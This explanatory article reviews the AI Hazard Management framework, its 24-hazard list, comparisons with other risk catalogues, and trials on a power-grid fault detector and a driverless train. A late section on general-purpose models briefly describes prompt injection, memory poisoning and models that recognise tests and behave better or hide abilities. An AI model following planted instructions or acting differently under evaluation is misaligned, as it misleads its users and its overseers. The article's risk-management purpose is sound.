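# The AI Hazard Management framework of Schnitzer and coauthors

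## What the framework defines and how its process works

AI Hazard Management (AIHM) is a procedure for finding, assessing and treating the root causes of risk in machine learning systems while engineers build and run them. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) call these causes "AI hazards" in *AI Hazard Management*. They list 24 hazards and provide a taxonomy for sorting them and a three-step process for working through them during development.

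Schnitzer and coauthors illustrate the problem with pedestrian detection in self-driving cars. The risk is that a detector finds some people less reliably than others. They cite a study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern in which standard object detectors did better on light-skinned pedestrians than on dark-skinned ones. Several faults could produce this risk. The training images may be biased because of how someone collected or prepared them. Or the fault may lie in the model, if its developers chose a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) that gives no weight to equal treatment, or judged the model by a metric that doesn't show the difference. Better images would not fix a badly chosen loss function, so an engineer who knows only the risk does not yet know what to repair.

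Later measurements suggest more possible causes of missed detections. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. Children, like missed pedestrians generally, tended to take up less of the image, so size may partly explain the difference. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) also reports differences that depend on a pedestrian's pose.

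Ronald Schnitzer and Sonja Zillner worked at both Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, and their coauthors Andreas Hapfelmeier and Sven Gaube worked at Siemens. The four posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 25 October 2023 and revised it on 7 March 2024. The published version is in the proceedings of FAIEMA 2023, a conference in Greece on AI, ethics and multidisciplinary applications.

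Schnitzer and coauthors wanted to fill a gap between two kinds of existing guidance. They found general risk standards and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, too abstract to put into practice. Safety assurance cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, are more detailed but do not fully cover legal, economic and reputational risk.

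Schnitzer and coauthors modeled AIHM on older engineering methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts investigate how a particular system could fail. In preliminary hazard analysis (PHA), they start from a ready-made list of significant hazards associated with the design. The first annex of the EU's machinery directive contains such a list for a whole sector. AIHM follows the PHA pattern. Somebody compiles the list once, and each project team picks out the hazards that apply to its project.

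### From source of harm to cause

"Hazard" already had a settled meaning in safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage.

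Individual industries narrow the definition. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour. That works for a broken brake controller, but a camera system can have no fault in this sense and still overlook a pedestrian. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Schnitzer and his coauthors worked from the 2019 edition. In the current one, ISO (2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, and describes a chain of causes leading up to it. Applied to the pedestrian detector, the chain looks roughly like this:

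| Link in the chain | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Cause inside development | The training images include too few dark-skinned pedestrians |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector is weak on dark-skinned pedestrians |
| Triggering condition, then output insufficiency | The light fades and the detector misses somebody |
| Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle | The car does not brake |
| Hazardous event | A person is crossing in front of it |
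| Harm | The car hits the person |

ISO uses "hazard" for the danger that the car's behaviour creates, which appears well down the table. Schnitzer and colleagues apply the word to the top row, defining AI hazards as the underlying causes of an AI system's inability to uphold its intended functionality. They add that AI hazards are "in essence" potential sources of harm, which is how Guide 51 defines a hazard. That definition fits only loosely here, because a shortage of images can injure someone only if everything further down the table also happens.

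The meaning of "intended functionality" also changes when the concept is extended from cars to AI in general. For a self-driving car, Schnitzer and coauthors take it to mean operating safely in any operational scenario. For other systems, it depends on the application. A plain classifier violates it by misclassifying something, while a tool that screens job applications must also avoid discriminating by gender. ISO defines intended functionality as "specified functionality", which differs from this wider reading whenever an intended requirement isn't written down. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), the railway follow-up to AIHM, treats the discrepancy between what people intend and what they specify as a fundamental obstacle to assuring AI safety. The wider reading lets AIHM cover fairness, but the team must also write down the intention in full. If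 nobody lists equal accuracy among the requirements, biased images may not be identified as a hazard.

The authors distinguish the AI system from the AI application. Following the draft EU AI Act, they define the system as the software. The application adds the hardware and the surroundings in which it operates. In a self-driving car, the system includes the models that segment lanes and detect pedestrians, and the application adds the vehicle and the road.

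Other publications often use "AI hazard" differently. In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, AI hazards are potential dangers, while incidents are cases in which harm has occurred. According to techUK, a British technology trade association, the OECD defines a "serious AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster. The OECD also collects hazards from news coverage, as it explains in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, but the news would rarely report a hazard such as a mislabelled training set.

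The nearest equivalent to the AIHM term is "risk source" in the general standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (ISO, 2018), which defines it as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. Schnitzer's group later moved towards that vocabulary. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) refers to "AI-specific risk sources" where the 2023 paper referred to hazards.

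### What the new meaning gains and loses

The main practical advantage of working on causes is that engineers can inspect labels and design decisions long before there is a car to test. This matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software, because a learned system's behaviour comes implicitly from large amounts of data, and the authors consider it hard to evaluate directly in operation. The systematic problems behind bad behaviour are easier to examine. One cause can also create several kinds of risk. Biased pedestrian images, for example, endanger people and may also expose the manufacturer to lawsuits and bad publicity. A method that starts from causes therefore suits the authors' aim of covering more than safety.

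Because AIHM treats causes, its connection to harm is weaker. The same share of wrong labels might be a nuisance in a program that sorts holiday photographs and lethal in a car, so severity can't be judged from the labels alone. Probability is just as hard to determine. In the 2024 follow-up, which also relies on treating causes, Schnitzer and colleagues concede that dealing with AI-specific concerns does not by itself yield an estimate of how likely a system is to do harm. They regard their method as one part of a wider safety argument, and that seems the right way to read AIHM too.

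A list of causes can also miss how they interact. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) draws on the system-safety tradition, which treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people, processes and surroundings. In this view, analyzing the model, the development team and the user separately cannot replace studying them together. In one example from ISO's SOTIF standard, a car has a highway assistant that sometimes steers wrongly and a camera that sometimes fails to detect an inattentive driver. Harm occurs only if the steering goes wrong while the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect it. Someone who checks the steering and the camera separately may judge each weakness tolerable and never consider the combination.

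AIHM partly addresses this. Some of its hazards concern the whole application, and the team must look for side effects when it treats a hazard. But neither provision is a search for dangerous combinations, so a developer of a safety-critical product would still need a conventional hazard analysis of the complete system.

### The three axes of the taxonomy

The taxonomy sorts each hazard along three axes: when to deal with it, how, and at what level.

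The "when" axis divides the life cycle into five stages: scoping; data collection and preparation; modelling; evaluation and deployment; and monitoring and maintenance. Published life-cycle models differ mainly in how finely they divide the same process. The authors gave data its own stage because so many hazards arise there, and merged evaluation with deployment because developers evaluate continuously. Biased data arises during collection and preparation, while data drift, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data, arises during operation. A hazard can also belong to more than one stage. For example, a poor understanding of the data causes problems in both data preparation and modelling.

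The "how" axis is the hazard's mode, and it has the most influence on what the team does next:

- *Technical* hazards have measurements and remedies that may even run automatically. Overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training data, shows up as a gap between its performance on that data and on a separate validation set. Regularisation, which penalises overly complicated solutions, is one remedy.
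- *Socio-technical* hazards, such as those involving discrimination or privacy, have metrics too, but somebody must choose among them. Neither concept has a uniform technical definition, so the choice depends on social and cultural values.
- *Procedural* hazards come from what people do during development, for instance a developer's choice of an unsuitable model. They are hard to put a number on, so the authors suggest qualitative checks such as a written justification.

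The "where" axis distinguishes the system level from the application level, and this distinction largely determines who has to act. The AI developer has the main responsibility for a hazard in the software. A hazard that affects the whole application needs a broader group, including experts in the field where the system will be used.

### The process step by step

The team runs the process alongside development at every stage of the life cycle to catch each hazard as early as possible.

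The process begins with *AI hazard identification*, which filters the list of hazards twice. The first filter keeps only hazards that can arise in the current life-cycle stage, such as data preparation. Domain experts and data scientists then remove hazards that don't matter for the use case, based on the technique (reinforcement learning has different problems from supervised learning) and the setting (recruitment differs from predicting when factory machines need maintenance). They must record and justify every inclusion and exclusion, so an auditor can see why a hazard was excluded and challenge the reason.

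However, filtering can only remove hazards from a list, and the 2023 description includes no step for finding unlisted ones. An FMEA of the particular system might provide such a step. In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues told users of the later method to add new concerns as they uncover them.

*AI risk assessment* comes next. For technical and socio-technical hazards, the team chooses a metric and an acceptance criterion, usually a threshold that the metric must meet. In the pedestrian example, the metric might be the difference in miss rates between two groups. The team must decide how large a difference to tolerate, as the framework doesn't specify a number. The authors want domain experts, data scientists and business representatives to set the criteria together, because the same error can have very different consequences. In their example, a medical system overlooking a sick patient could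 be far more serious than a recruitment system overlooking a suitable applicant, so the tolerable rates should differ. For procedural hazards, the people involved write down and justify what they did, and a second person judges whether the account is correct and makes sense.

If the result is not tolerable, the team moves on to *AI risk treatment*. Suppose that small disturbances in the input change a model's output too much. The team could retrain the model on additional, deliberately altered examples or, where that is too complicated or expensive, change the cost function. Either remedy may cause other problems. Regularisation, for instance, can make a model more robust but less accurate overall, so that it fails an accuracy criterion it used to pass. The authors therefore ask for a trade-off analysis before the team picks a remedy and a fresh assessment afterwards. Guide 51 contains a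 more general version of this warning, about measures that reduce one risk and create another.

The loop ends when the system meets all the acceptance criteria or the team concludes that the system cannot meet them. In both cases the team documents each action and the reasoning behind each decision. If any hazard remains intolerable, the team must notify the developer, and additional safeguards must follow. This order resembles that of Guide 51, in which designers first try to make the product inherently safe and only then add guards and protective devices. AIHM requires notice only to the developer, who may well have taken part in the process and know already, whereas ISO calls for decision makers and other stakeholders to know what risk remains after treatment.

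### How it fits ISO 31000

Schnitzer and his coauthors kept the general structure of ISO 31000 so that companies could fit AIHM into their existing risk procedures. They describe risk identification, estimation, evaluation and treatment as the standard's four main components. Estimation, which the 2018 edition calls "risk analysis", determines the nature and size of the risk. Evaluation compares the result with criteria to decide whether to act. The authors found that these two steps overlap heavily in AI development and merged them into AI risk assessment. This term can mislead readers who know the standard, because ISO's "risk assessment" also includes identification. Companies cannot use AIHM to get certified to ISO 31000, because ISO does not offer the standard for certification.

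Because AIHM merges risk estimation with risk evaluation, a team can go straight from a metric to a pass or a fail without first stating how large the risk is, as a separate estimation step would require. Schnitzer and coauthors do not discuss this consequence. Their paper gives no formula for the probability or severity of harm, and both enter only through the judgement of the people who set the thresholds. ISO 31000 has no such formula either, but organisations following it should consider how they will define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how they will take combinations of risks into account. In SOTIF, an acceptance criterion can refer directly to harm. One of ISO's examples is a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. An AIHM team could adopt a criterion like that for the whole application, but it would have to work out for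 itself how many accidents would result from a given share of wrong labels or a given gap in miss rates.

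## The list of 24 hazards and the literature behind it

AIHM teams filter a list of 24 hazards. Schnitzer and colleagues gave each hazard a short description and a tag for each of the taxonomy's three axes. The table below paraphrases the entries and keeps their numbering. The stages are scoping (1), data collection and preparation (2), modelling (3), evaluation and deployment (4), and monitoring and maintenance (5).

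| No. | Hazard in plain words | Stages | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor description of the operating conditions (the operational design domain, or ODD) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
| 2 | Unsuitable degree of automation | 1, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
| 3 | Badly planned performance requirements or metrics | 1, 3, 4, 5 | procedural | system |
| 4 | Gaps in the development records | 1, 2, 3 | procedural | system |
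| 5 | Unsuitable degree of transparency for users | 1, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
| 6 | Missing hardware requirements | 1, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
| 7 | Untrustworthy data source | 2 | procedural | system |
| 8 | Poor understanding of the data | 2, 3 | procedural | system |
| 9 | Data that put groups of people at a disadvantage (discriminative data bias) | 2 | socio-technical | system |
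| 10 | Harm to people's data privacy | 2 | socio-technical | system |
| 11 | Wrong data labels | 2 | technical | system |
| 12 | Malicious training data planted by an attacker (data poisoning) | 2 | technical | system |
| 13 | Training data that do not match operation (insufficient data representation) | 2 | technical | system |
| 14 | Synthetic data too unlike real data | 2 | technical | system |
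| 15 | Test data used during development | 2 | procedural | system |
| 16 | Poor model design choices | 1, 3 | procedural | system |
| 17 | Over- or underfitting | 3 | technical | system |
| 18 | Lack of explainability | 3 | socio-technical | system |
| 19 | Unreliability on rare or ambiguous inputs (corner cases) | 3 | technical | system |
| 20 | Large changes in output after small changes in input (lack of robustness) | 3 | technical | system |
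| 21 | Missing or wrong confidence estimates | 3 | technical | system |
| 22 | Unexpected gap between test data and operational data | 4 | technical | application |
| 23 | Inputs that change over time (data drift) | 5 | technical | system |
| 24 | Correct answers that change over time (concept drift) | 5 | technical | system |

Of the 24 hazards, 11 are technical, 10 are procedural and 3 are socio-technical. Nineteen are at system level and five at application level. The data stage has the most hazards, with 11. Modelling has 9, scoping and monitoring have 7 each, and the evaluation and deployment stage has 6. These counts add up to 40 rather than 24 because eight hazards, all procedural, appear at more than one stage. Each technical or socio-technical hazard is assigned to only one stage, which causes problems if a team relies on the stage filter alone.

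### Hazards that are easy to confuse

Data drift and concept drift both arise after deployment, and both can make a model worse even if nobody changes it. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. Data drift occurs if the bank starts lending to students, because the model then has to judge ages and incomes that were rare in its training data. Concept drift occurs if the applicants stay the same but interest rates rise, and people with a given income and debt default more often than before. If *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer, data drift is a change in P(*x*) and concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*). Schnitzer and his coauthors define concept drift as a change in the relationship between the inputs and the "model output", but they presumably mean the correct output, since the relationship between the inputs and the model's own output normally stays fixed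 until somebody retrains the model.

The two kinds of drift need different monitoring. Software can detect data drift by comparing new inputs with the training data. The bank usually has to wait to see who repays before it can detect concept drift. A team that monitors only the inputs could report that data drift is under control and never notice that the model's predictions had become outdated.

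The border between insufficient data representation and discriminative data bias is less clear. Representation concerns whether the training data match what the system will encounter in operation and include enough examples, even of rare situations. Discriminative bias concerns flawed data that systematically disadvantage groups of people. A shortage of foggy nights in a pedestrian dataset is a problem of representation only. A record of past hiring decisions may represent the applicants accurately and still be discriminatory, because the people making the decisions favoured men. A shortage of dark-skinned pedestrians fits both entries. Schnitzer and coauthors say that other hazards cover "bias" in the sense of poor representation, yet they also mention how the data are distributed when they describe discriminative bias.

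Whether the team files a problem under representation or discrimination affects what it does next, since the first is a technical hazard and the second a socio-technical one. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a dataset with the same proportion may contain too few wheelchairs for the detector to learn from. A technical check of sample sizes might reveal the shortage, but the team would still have to decide which other groups to compare and how large a difference in miss rates to accept.

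Robustness and corner cases also differ. A detector lacks robustness if slight camera noise makes it miss a pedestrian. A person in a carnival costume is a corner case, and a detector that handles noise well may still miss that person. Confidence estimates (hazard 21) help with both, since a car can slow down when its detector's confidence is low.

Some of the hazards overlap or depend on each other. Hazards 13, 22 and 23 all describe a mismatch between the data used in development and the data in operation. They differ mainly in whether the mismatch arises or comes to light during data preparation, at deployment or later. All three are hard to manage if the team has neglected hazard 1, because the team needs a description of the operating conditions to know what the data should match.

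### What the stage filter can miss

Suppose a team building a pedestrian detector has finished its dataset and is starting to train the model. The stage filter leaves nine hazards (3, 4, 8 and 16 to 21), which concern performance requirements, records, understanding of the data, design choices, over- and underfitting, explainability, corner cases, robustness and confidence estimates. The second filter, which depends on the use case, would probably remove none of them, because all nine can affect a neural network that looks for people in camera images. A team using a small decision tree, with rules anyone can read, could drop explainability and write down the reason.

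To assess robustness, the team might add noise and blur to its images and measure how much the miss rate rises. If the rise stays within the agreed limit, the hazard counts as tolerable. Once the car is on the road, the filter for stage 5 leaves hazards 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 23 and 24, which no longer include robustness.

The disturbances can change even if the model does not. A lens gets scratched, or a garage fits a replacement camera with a different kind of noise. The earlier test covered only the disturbances that the engineers had thought of. A check for data drift may detect the change, but it measures how far the inputs have moved, not how much the outputs get worse. A small shift may be enough to make a fragile model miss pedestrians.

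Retraining, which Schnitzer and his coauthors suggest as a response to drift, creates another gap because the retrained model may be less robust than the one it replaces. A careful team should catch this in the fresh assessment that follows each remedy. It would be safer to treat each stage tag as the earliest point to look for a hazard, and to repeat the modelling checks in operation.

### How the authors compiled the list

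Schnitzer and his coauthors wanted the list to reflect the views of developers, users, industry associations, standards bodies and civil society, and to draw on fields from healthcare to security. They cite 21 works in support of the 24 hazards. Between them, three earlier catalogues support 16 of the hazards. Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) supports nine, a 2020 paper by Willers and colleagues on deep learning in safety-critical perception supports eight, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, supports seven.

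Schnitzer and coauthors then consolidated the material around the risk-related requirements of one industrial project, a fault detector for power grids. They call the resulting list initial and preliminary, and say it mainly covers deep neural networks. These limits are hard to reconcile with their stated aim of covering "all AI hazards".

Schnitzer and coauthors describe no databases or search terms, and they give no rule for what counts as a hazard or for when two problems should share an entry. This makes omissions hard to interpret. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the eight sources of risk from Steimers and Schneider's catalogue. Fairness, privacy, automation, transparency, security and hardware have clear counterparts among the 24 hazards, but technological maturity, roughly how well tried a technology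 is, has none. Perhaps Schnitzer and coauthors thought it irrelevant to the power grid, or considered it part of poor model design. Without an inclusion rule, a reader cannot tell whether they rejected it or overlooked it.

Every hazard on the list has at least one publication behind it, which an engineer can cite when persuading a manager that wrong labels deserve attention. The list may still be incomplete, because a synthesis of published work cannot include problems that nobody has described.

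The number of supporting works is also a poor guide to how common or serious each hazard is. Robustness and data drift have four each, while an untrustworthy data source has one, but that may reflect what researchers like to study. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly warns in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) that how often documents mention a mitigation does not necessarily reflect its importance or its use in practice. Counting the entries in the AIHM list is no better a guide, since the count depends on how finely Schnitzer and coauthors divided the subject. Overfitting and underfitting, which are opposite faults, share one entry, while a mismatch with operational data takes up three.

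Incident records would be a better source for frequencies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a study by Li and colleagues of 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. But public reports usually start from the harm, and the development fault that caused it may never be discovered.

### Comparison with broader catalogues

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) give an example of a documented search in *The AI Risk Repository*. They registered their protocol in advance, searched the Scopus database and seven preprint servers, and published their exclusion rules. They selected 43 documents from 17,288 records, and later recommendations raised the total to 74. The March 2026 version of the repository contains 1,725 risks.

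The MIT AI Risk Repository includes the AIHM list, and its slide deck on 65 frameworks, *AI Risk Frameworks* (2025), reproduces all 24 hazards. Inclusion means that the list met the project's criteria for an original classification of AI risks across several sectors, not that its contents were tested. According to the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author extracts and classifies the risks in each framework added after the first version.

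Slattery and his coauthors sort AI risks into 24 subdomains, the same number as the AIHM hazards, by coincidence. The frameworks they reviewed cover eight subdomains on average, and none covers more than 20. By a rough matching, the AIHM hazards fall into about six of these subdomains: unfair discrimination, unequal performance, privacy, security, lack of capability or robustness, and lack of transparency. The AIHM list omits misinformation, fraud, job losses and environmental damage.

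Most of these omissions follow from the framework's definition of an AI hazard, since job losses, for example, can result from a system that works exactly as intended. Fraud is less clear-cut, because a developer may want a chatbot to refuse to help swindlers. If the chatbot helps them anyway, it violates its intended functionality, and the list has no entry for the cause.

AIHM is, however, stronger on development than most of the collection. Only 13% of the risks in the MIT database arise before deployment, and 62% arise after it. In AIHM, 21 of the 24 hazards have a tag for scoping, data or modelling. These figures measure different things, since many of the MIT entries are harms and the AIHM entries are causes. But an engineer looking for something to inspect before release will find the AIHM list more helpful.

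Privacy is an exception. AIHM assigns it only to the data stage, whereas Slattery and colleagues include systems that memorise and leak personal data, which can happen only once a model has been trained.

The larger catalogue is also limited, because it collects published frameworks and can miss risks those frameworks omit. Its compilers could not record how likely or severe the risks are or how they interact, and they have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks consistently.

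Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take a different approach, adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries. An assessor searches for hazards by examining a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to affect. The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm in society and estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This could reveal a danger even in a model with no labelling errors and no drift. It also provides an estimate of risk, which AIHM does not, although for new kinds of failure the estimate depends largely on judgement. Wisakanto and her coauthors object to assessments that cover only a selection of commonly cited hazards, and their objection applies to any team that treats the AIHM list as complete.

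### General-purpose models and agents

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes a related criticism of existing standards.

According to a February 2026 paper, most risk management standards for AI date from before frontier models and suit narrow systems. The AIHM list also suits narrow systems, even though ChatGPT was almost a year old when the framework was published. A pedestrian detector has one job, and its developers can describe the roads it will work on. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot describe every use in advance, and so has no obvious operational design domain to specify and no single intended functionality to protect. A company that uses such a model for one task can define both, but it may never see the training data, and 11 of the 24 hazards belong at least partly to the data stage.

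The list omits some causes of failure in these systems. One is prompt injection, which is included in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, one of the frameworks in the MIT slides. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Data poisoning does not cover this, because the attacker never touches the training data. Lack of robustness also fits poorly, because it concerns minor changes to the input, and a paragraph of new instructions is a larger change.

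Agents, which carry out tasks with tools and often keep notes between sessions, add further weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues mention memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what the agent has stored, and jailbreaks that involve several agents. AIHM does not cover multi-agent risks, and only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT review do.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for general-purpose AI. Some of its entries resemble AIHM hazards, such as poor calibration of a model's confidence. Others, including situational awareness and deliberate underperformance on evaluations, have no counterpart in AIHM. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, or hide an ability that the testers are looking for.

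The AIHM hazard closest to a model behaving differently under test is number 15, the use of test data during development, because both make test results misleading. Developers can prevent hazard 15 by keeping the test data separate, but separation does not help if the model can tell from the style of a question that it is being tested. This behavior also affects the rest of the list, since AIHM relies on metrics to decide whether technical hazards are tolerable. A good robustness score, for example, may be wrong.

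In the 2023 paper, Schnitzer and his coauthors announced an extension of the list and expected further use cases to reveal more hazards. One of their group's later lists has 22 items for railways, and another has 40 risk sources drawn from the AI Act.

Prompt injection would be easy to add to the list. A team could plant instructions in test documents, count how often the agent follows them and set a limit. The hazard would belong at the application level because the damage depends on which tools the agent can use. Dealing with a model that recognises tests would take more than a new entry. The team would also need evidence from outside the tests, for example by monitoring the model in ordinary use and comparing its behaviour there with its test results.

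## Trials on a power-grid fault detector and a driverless train

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrated AIHM on a neural network built to detect high-impedance ground faults in power grids. In these faults, current leaks into the ground through a poor conductor, such as a tree branch. Even specialists find the leak hard to recognise, but it can start a wildfire. The network's input is voltage and current over time, and its output is whether there is a fault. If it detects one, the system alerts a human operator, who decides what to do.

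The authors simulated the process by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours, instead of running it alongside the detector's development. They then described four of the 24 hazards, chosen to represent different stages of the life cycle.

### Four hazards in the power grid

The interview ruled out discriminative data bias at the filtering step because voltage and current readings contain nothing about people. That is reasonable for the readings themselves, but the authors also expect the detector's performance to vary with a grid's location and climate. If it misses more faults in one district, the residents there face a greater risk of fire. Whether that is unfair depends partly on who they are, which a team will not examine once it has ruled out the hazard.

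For robustness, the authors concentrated on noisy measurements. They set aside deliberate attacks because an attacker would need extreme effort to get manipulated data into the system. Data scientists and domain experts would create a disturbed copy of the data, mainly by simulation, and agree on the largest tolerable drop in performance. If the detector's performance dropped further, they would retrain and reassess it. The authors do not say how large a drop would be tolerable, or whether anyone measured one.

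Transparency mattered because an alarm can have severe consequences, such as shutting down the grid. A dashboard therefore shows the operator each alarm and the input data behind it. However, if specialists struggle to recognise these faults, seeing the raw signal may not help them spot a false alarm. A simple test would be to show operators a mix of true and false alarms and count how many they judge correctly.

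The plan for data drift was to retrain the model before using it in a new grid and to compare operational data with the training data at fixed intervals. Again, the plan gives no length for the intervals and no limit on how far the data may drift from the training data.

The case does not support Schnitzer and colleagues' conclusion that it "showed the framework's effectiveness in managing AI hazards". They report no metric values and do not compare the detector before and after treatment, so readers cannot tell whether it missed fewer faults. The interviews do show that people who know a project can work through the steps in a few hours and arrive at a sensible plan. The good fit between the list and the project is weak evidence, because Schnitzer and colleagues had consolidated the list around that project's requirements.

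### Why a driverless train needs a safety case

The next, more ambitious trial was part of safe.trAIn, a German research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led the project's 16 partners in studying how to show that a regional train could run safely with no staff on board. Existing driverless metros run on closed tracks, but on an open regional line, software would have to take over the driver's job of watching for people and obstacles.

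Railway engineers support safety claims with a safety assurance case. It starts with a claim, for instance that the train will detect a person on the track in time to brake, and then sets out the argument, evidence and assumptions behind it. An assessor can then question a specific point, such as whether the test images included enough fog.

Two European standards shape this work. EN 50126 covers the safety process over the life of a railway system, and EN 50129 covers safety cases for electronic signalling systems. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a process for safe.trAIn in which the train enters service only after an independent assessment of its safety case.

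Röhrig (2025), reporting for the testing company TÜV Rheinland in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, states that both standards still apply when a train contains AI. The software standard, EN 50716, is a bigger obstacle. It lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels, the grades of dependability that a safety function may need. A supplier can still use them but must justify doing so for the specific application. There is no standard set of measures for bringing an AI component up to a given level.

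EU rules offer three ways to show that a railway risk is acceptable: following recognised rules, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no universal rules for safety-critical machine learning and consider metros too protected for a full comparison. The safety argument must therefore rely mainly on explicit risk estimation.

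Learned software also makes the evidence harder to gather. Engineers can prevent many faults in conventional software by following design rules, or find them by analysis. According to Röhrig, only tests reveal the new kinds of fault in a learned system, and tests can never cover every situation. The project therefore added a "section 2½" to the technical safety report that EN 50129 calls for. It deals with uncertain behaviour, especially dangerous faults that testers found but developers could not remove.

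### From concerns to verifiable requirements

In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues adapted the hazard list to this setting in a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns (LAISC). An "AI safety concern" is an underlying, AI-specific issue that may harm a system's safety. The term is close to "AI hazard" but covers only safety.

A team first selects the concerns that matter for its system. It then breaks each one into concrete goals, because nobody can measure a concern as broad as "lack of robustness". For every goal, the team writes one or more verifiable, pass-or-fail requirements. It gathers evidence on these requirements over the life cycle, corrects whatever falls short and measures again. The evidence goes into the safety case.

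The authors illustrate the method with the train's track detector, a neural network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. One concern is wrong labels. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the network learns from contradictory examples. The requirements include written labelling guidelines, a test of the annotators' knowledge and a human check of a minimum share of the labels. The team would also train two copies of the network, one on accurate labels and one on deliberately corrupted ones, to see how much the errors matter.

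The requirements also cover procedural concerns. For poor model design choices, a number of independent experts must approve the written reasons. This is stricter than AIHM, which requires only one other person, but the team still has to decide how many experts are enough.

### A worked example with real and synthetic images

Accidents are rare, so the project needed artificial images of dangerous scenes. The worry is that a detector may do well on them and worse on real ones. LAISC limits the difference as follows:

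|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε

PI is a performance score, D_real and D_synth are the sets of real and synthetic images, and ε is the largest difference the team will accept. For the track detector, the score is the mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for one image is the number of pixels that are track in both the detector's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that are track in at least one. A perfect answer scores 1. If the real track covers 10,000 pixels and the detector marks 9,000, of which 8,000 are correct, the union is 10,000 + 9,000 − 8,000 = 11,000 pixels, and the IoU is 8,000/11,000, or about 0.73.

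The table applies the requirement to two imaginary detectors. All the numbers are invented.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU on real images | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Mean IoU on synthetic images | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Verdict if ε = 0.05 | fails | passes |
| Verdict if ε = 0.08 | passes | passes |

Detector A passes or fails depending only on ε. Detector B is much worse on real images but passes with either ε, because the requirement compares two scores and sets no minimum for either. Rejecting Detector B would take a separate requirement. LAISC does set minimum scores for robustness, but someone has to choose those numbers too.

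Mean IoU also gives little weight to distant track, which fills very few pixels because track looks narrower with distance. If 100 of the 10,000 track pixels show the most distant stretch and the detector misses only those, it still scores 0.99. But a train takes a long time to stop, so the detector must identify where the track leads far ahead.

Schnitzer and colleagues' second requirement for synthetic data is that the network's neurons respond similarly to real and synthetic images, because the network could score the same on both while processing them differently. Judging this similarity also requires a threshold. They want both sets of images to match in weather and other content, because a difference in scores might otherwise come from fog, for example, rather than from the images being artificial.

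### Who decides what is good enough

Schnitzer and coauthors leave the choice of the threshold ε to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. They say that no single method works for every metric, and they warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. A verifiable requirement therefore makes it easy to check whether a detector has met the threshold, but the experts still have to use judgement to set it.

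Ideally, engineers would work down from a target for the whole train. According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning that the system may fail in at most one of every 100 situations in which it has to act. It is unclear how to derive a permissible difference in IoU from this figure. Engineers would have to work out how often an error in marking the track causes the train to overlook an obstacle, and how often other sensors compensate.

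The 1% target is open to dispute. One simple estimate assumes that human drivers make an error once in 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding standard for software. But Thomas and Conrad also cite a statistical study of railway accidents by Lahneche and colleagues, in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, which would set a much lower standard.

Even an agreed target takes many tests to confirm. A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row, so a team would need roughly 300 flawless tests to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The tests would also have to represent real operation. Real dangerous encounters are too rare to supply that many tests, so the team would probably turn to synthetic images and face the same problem again.

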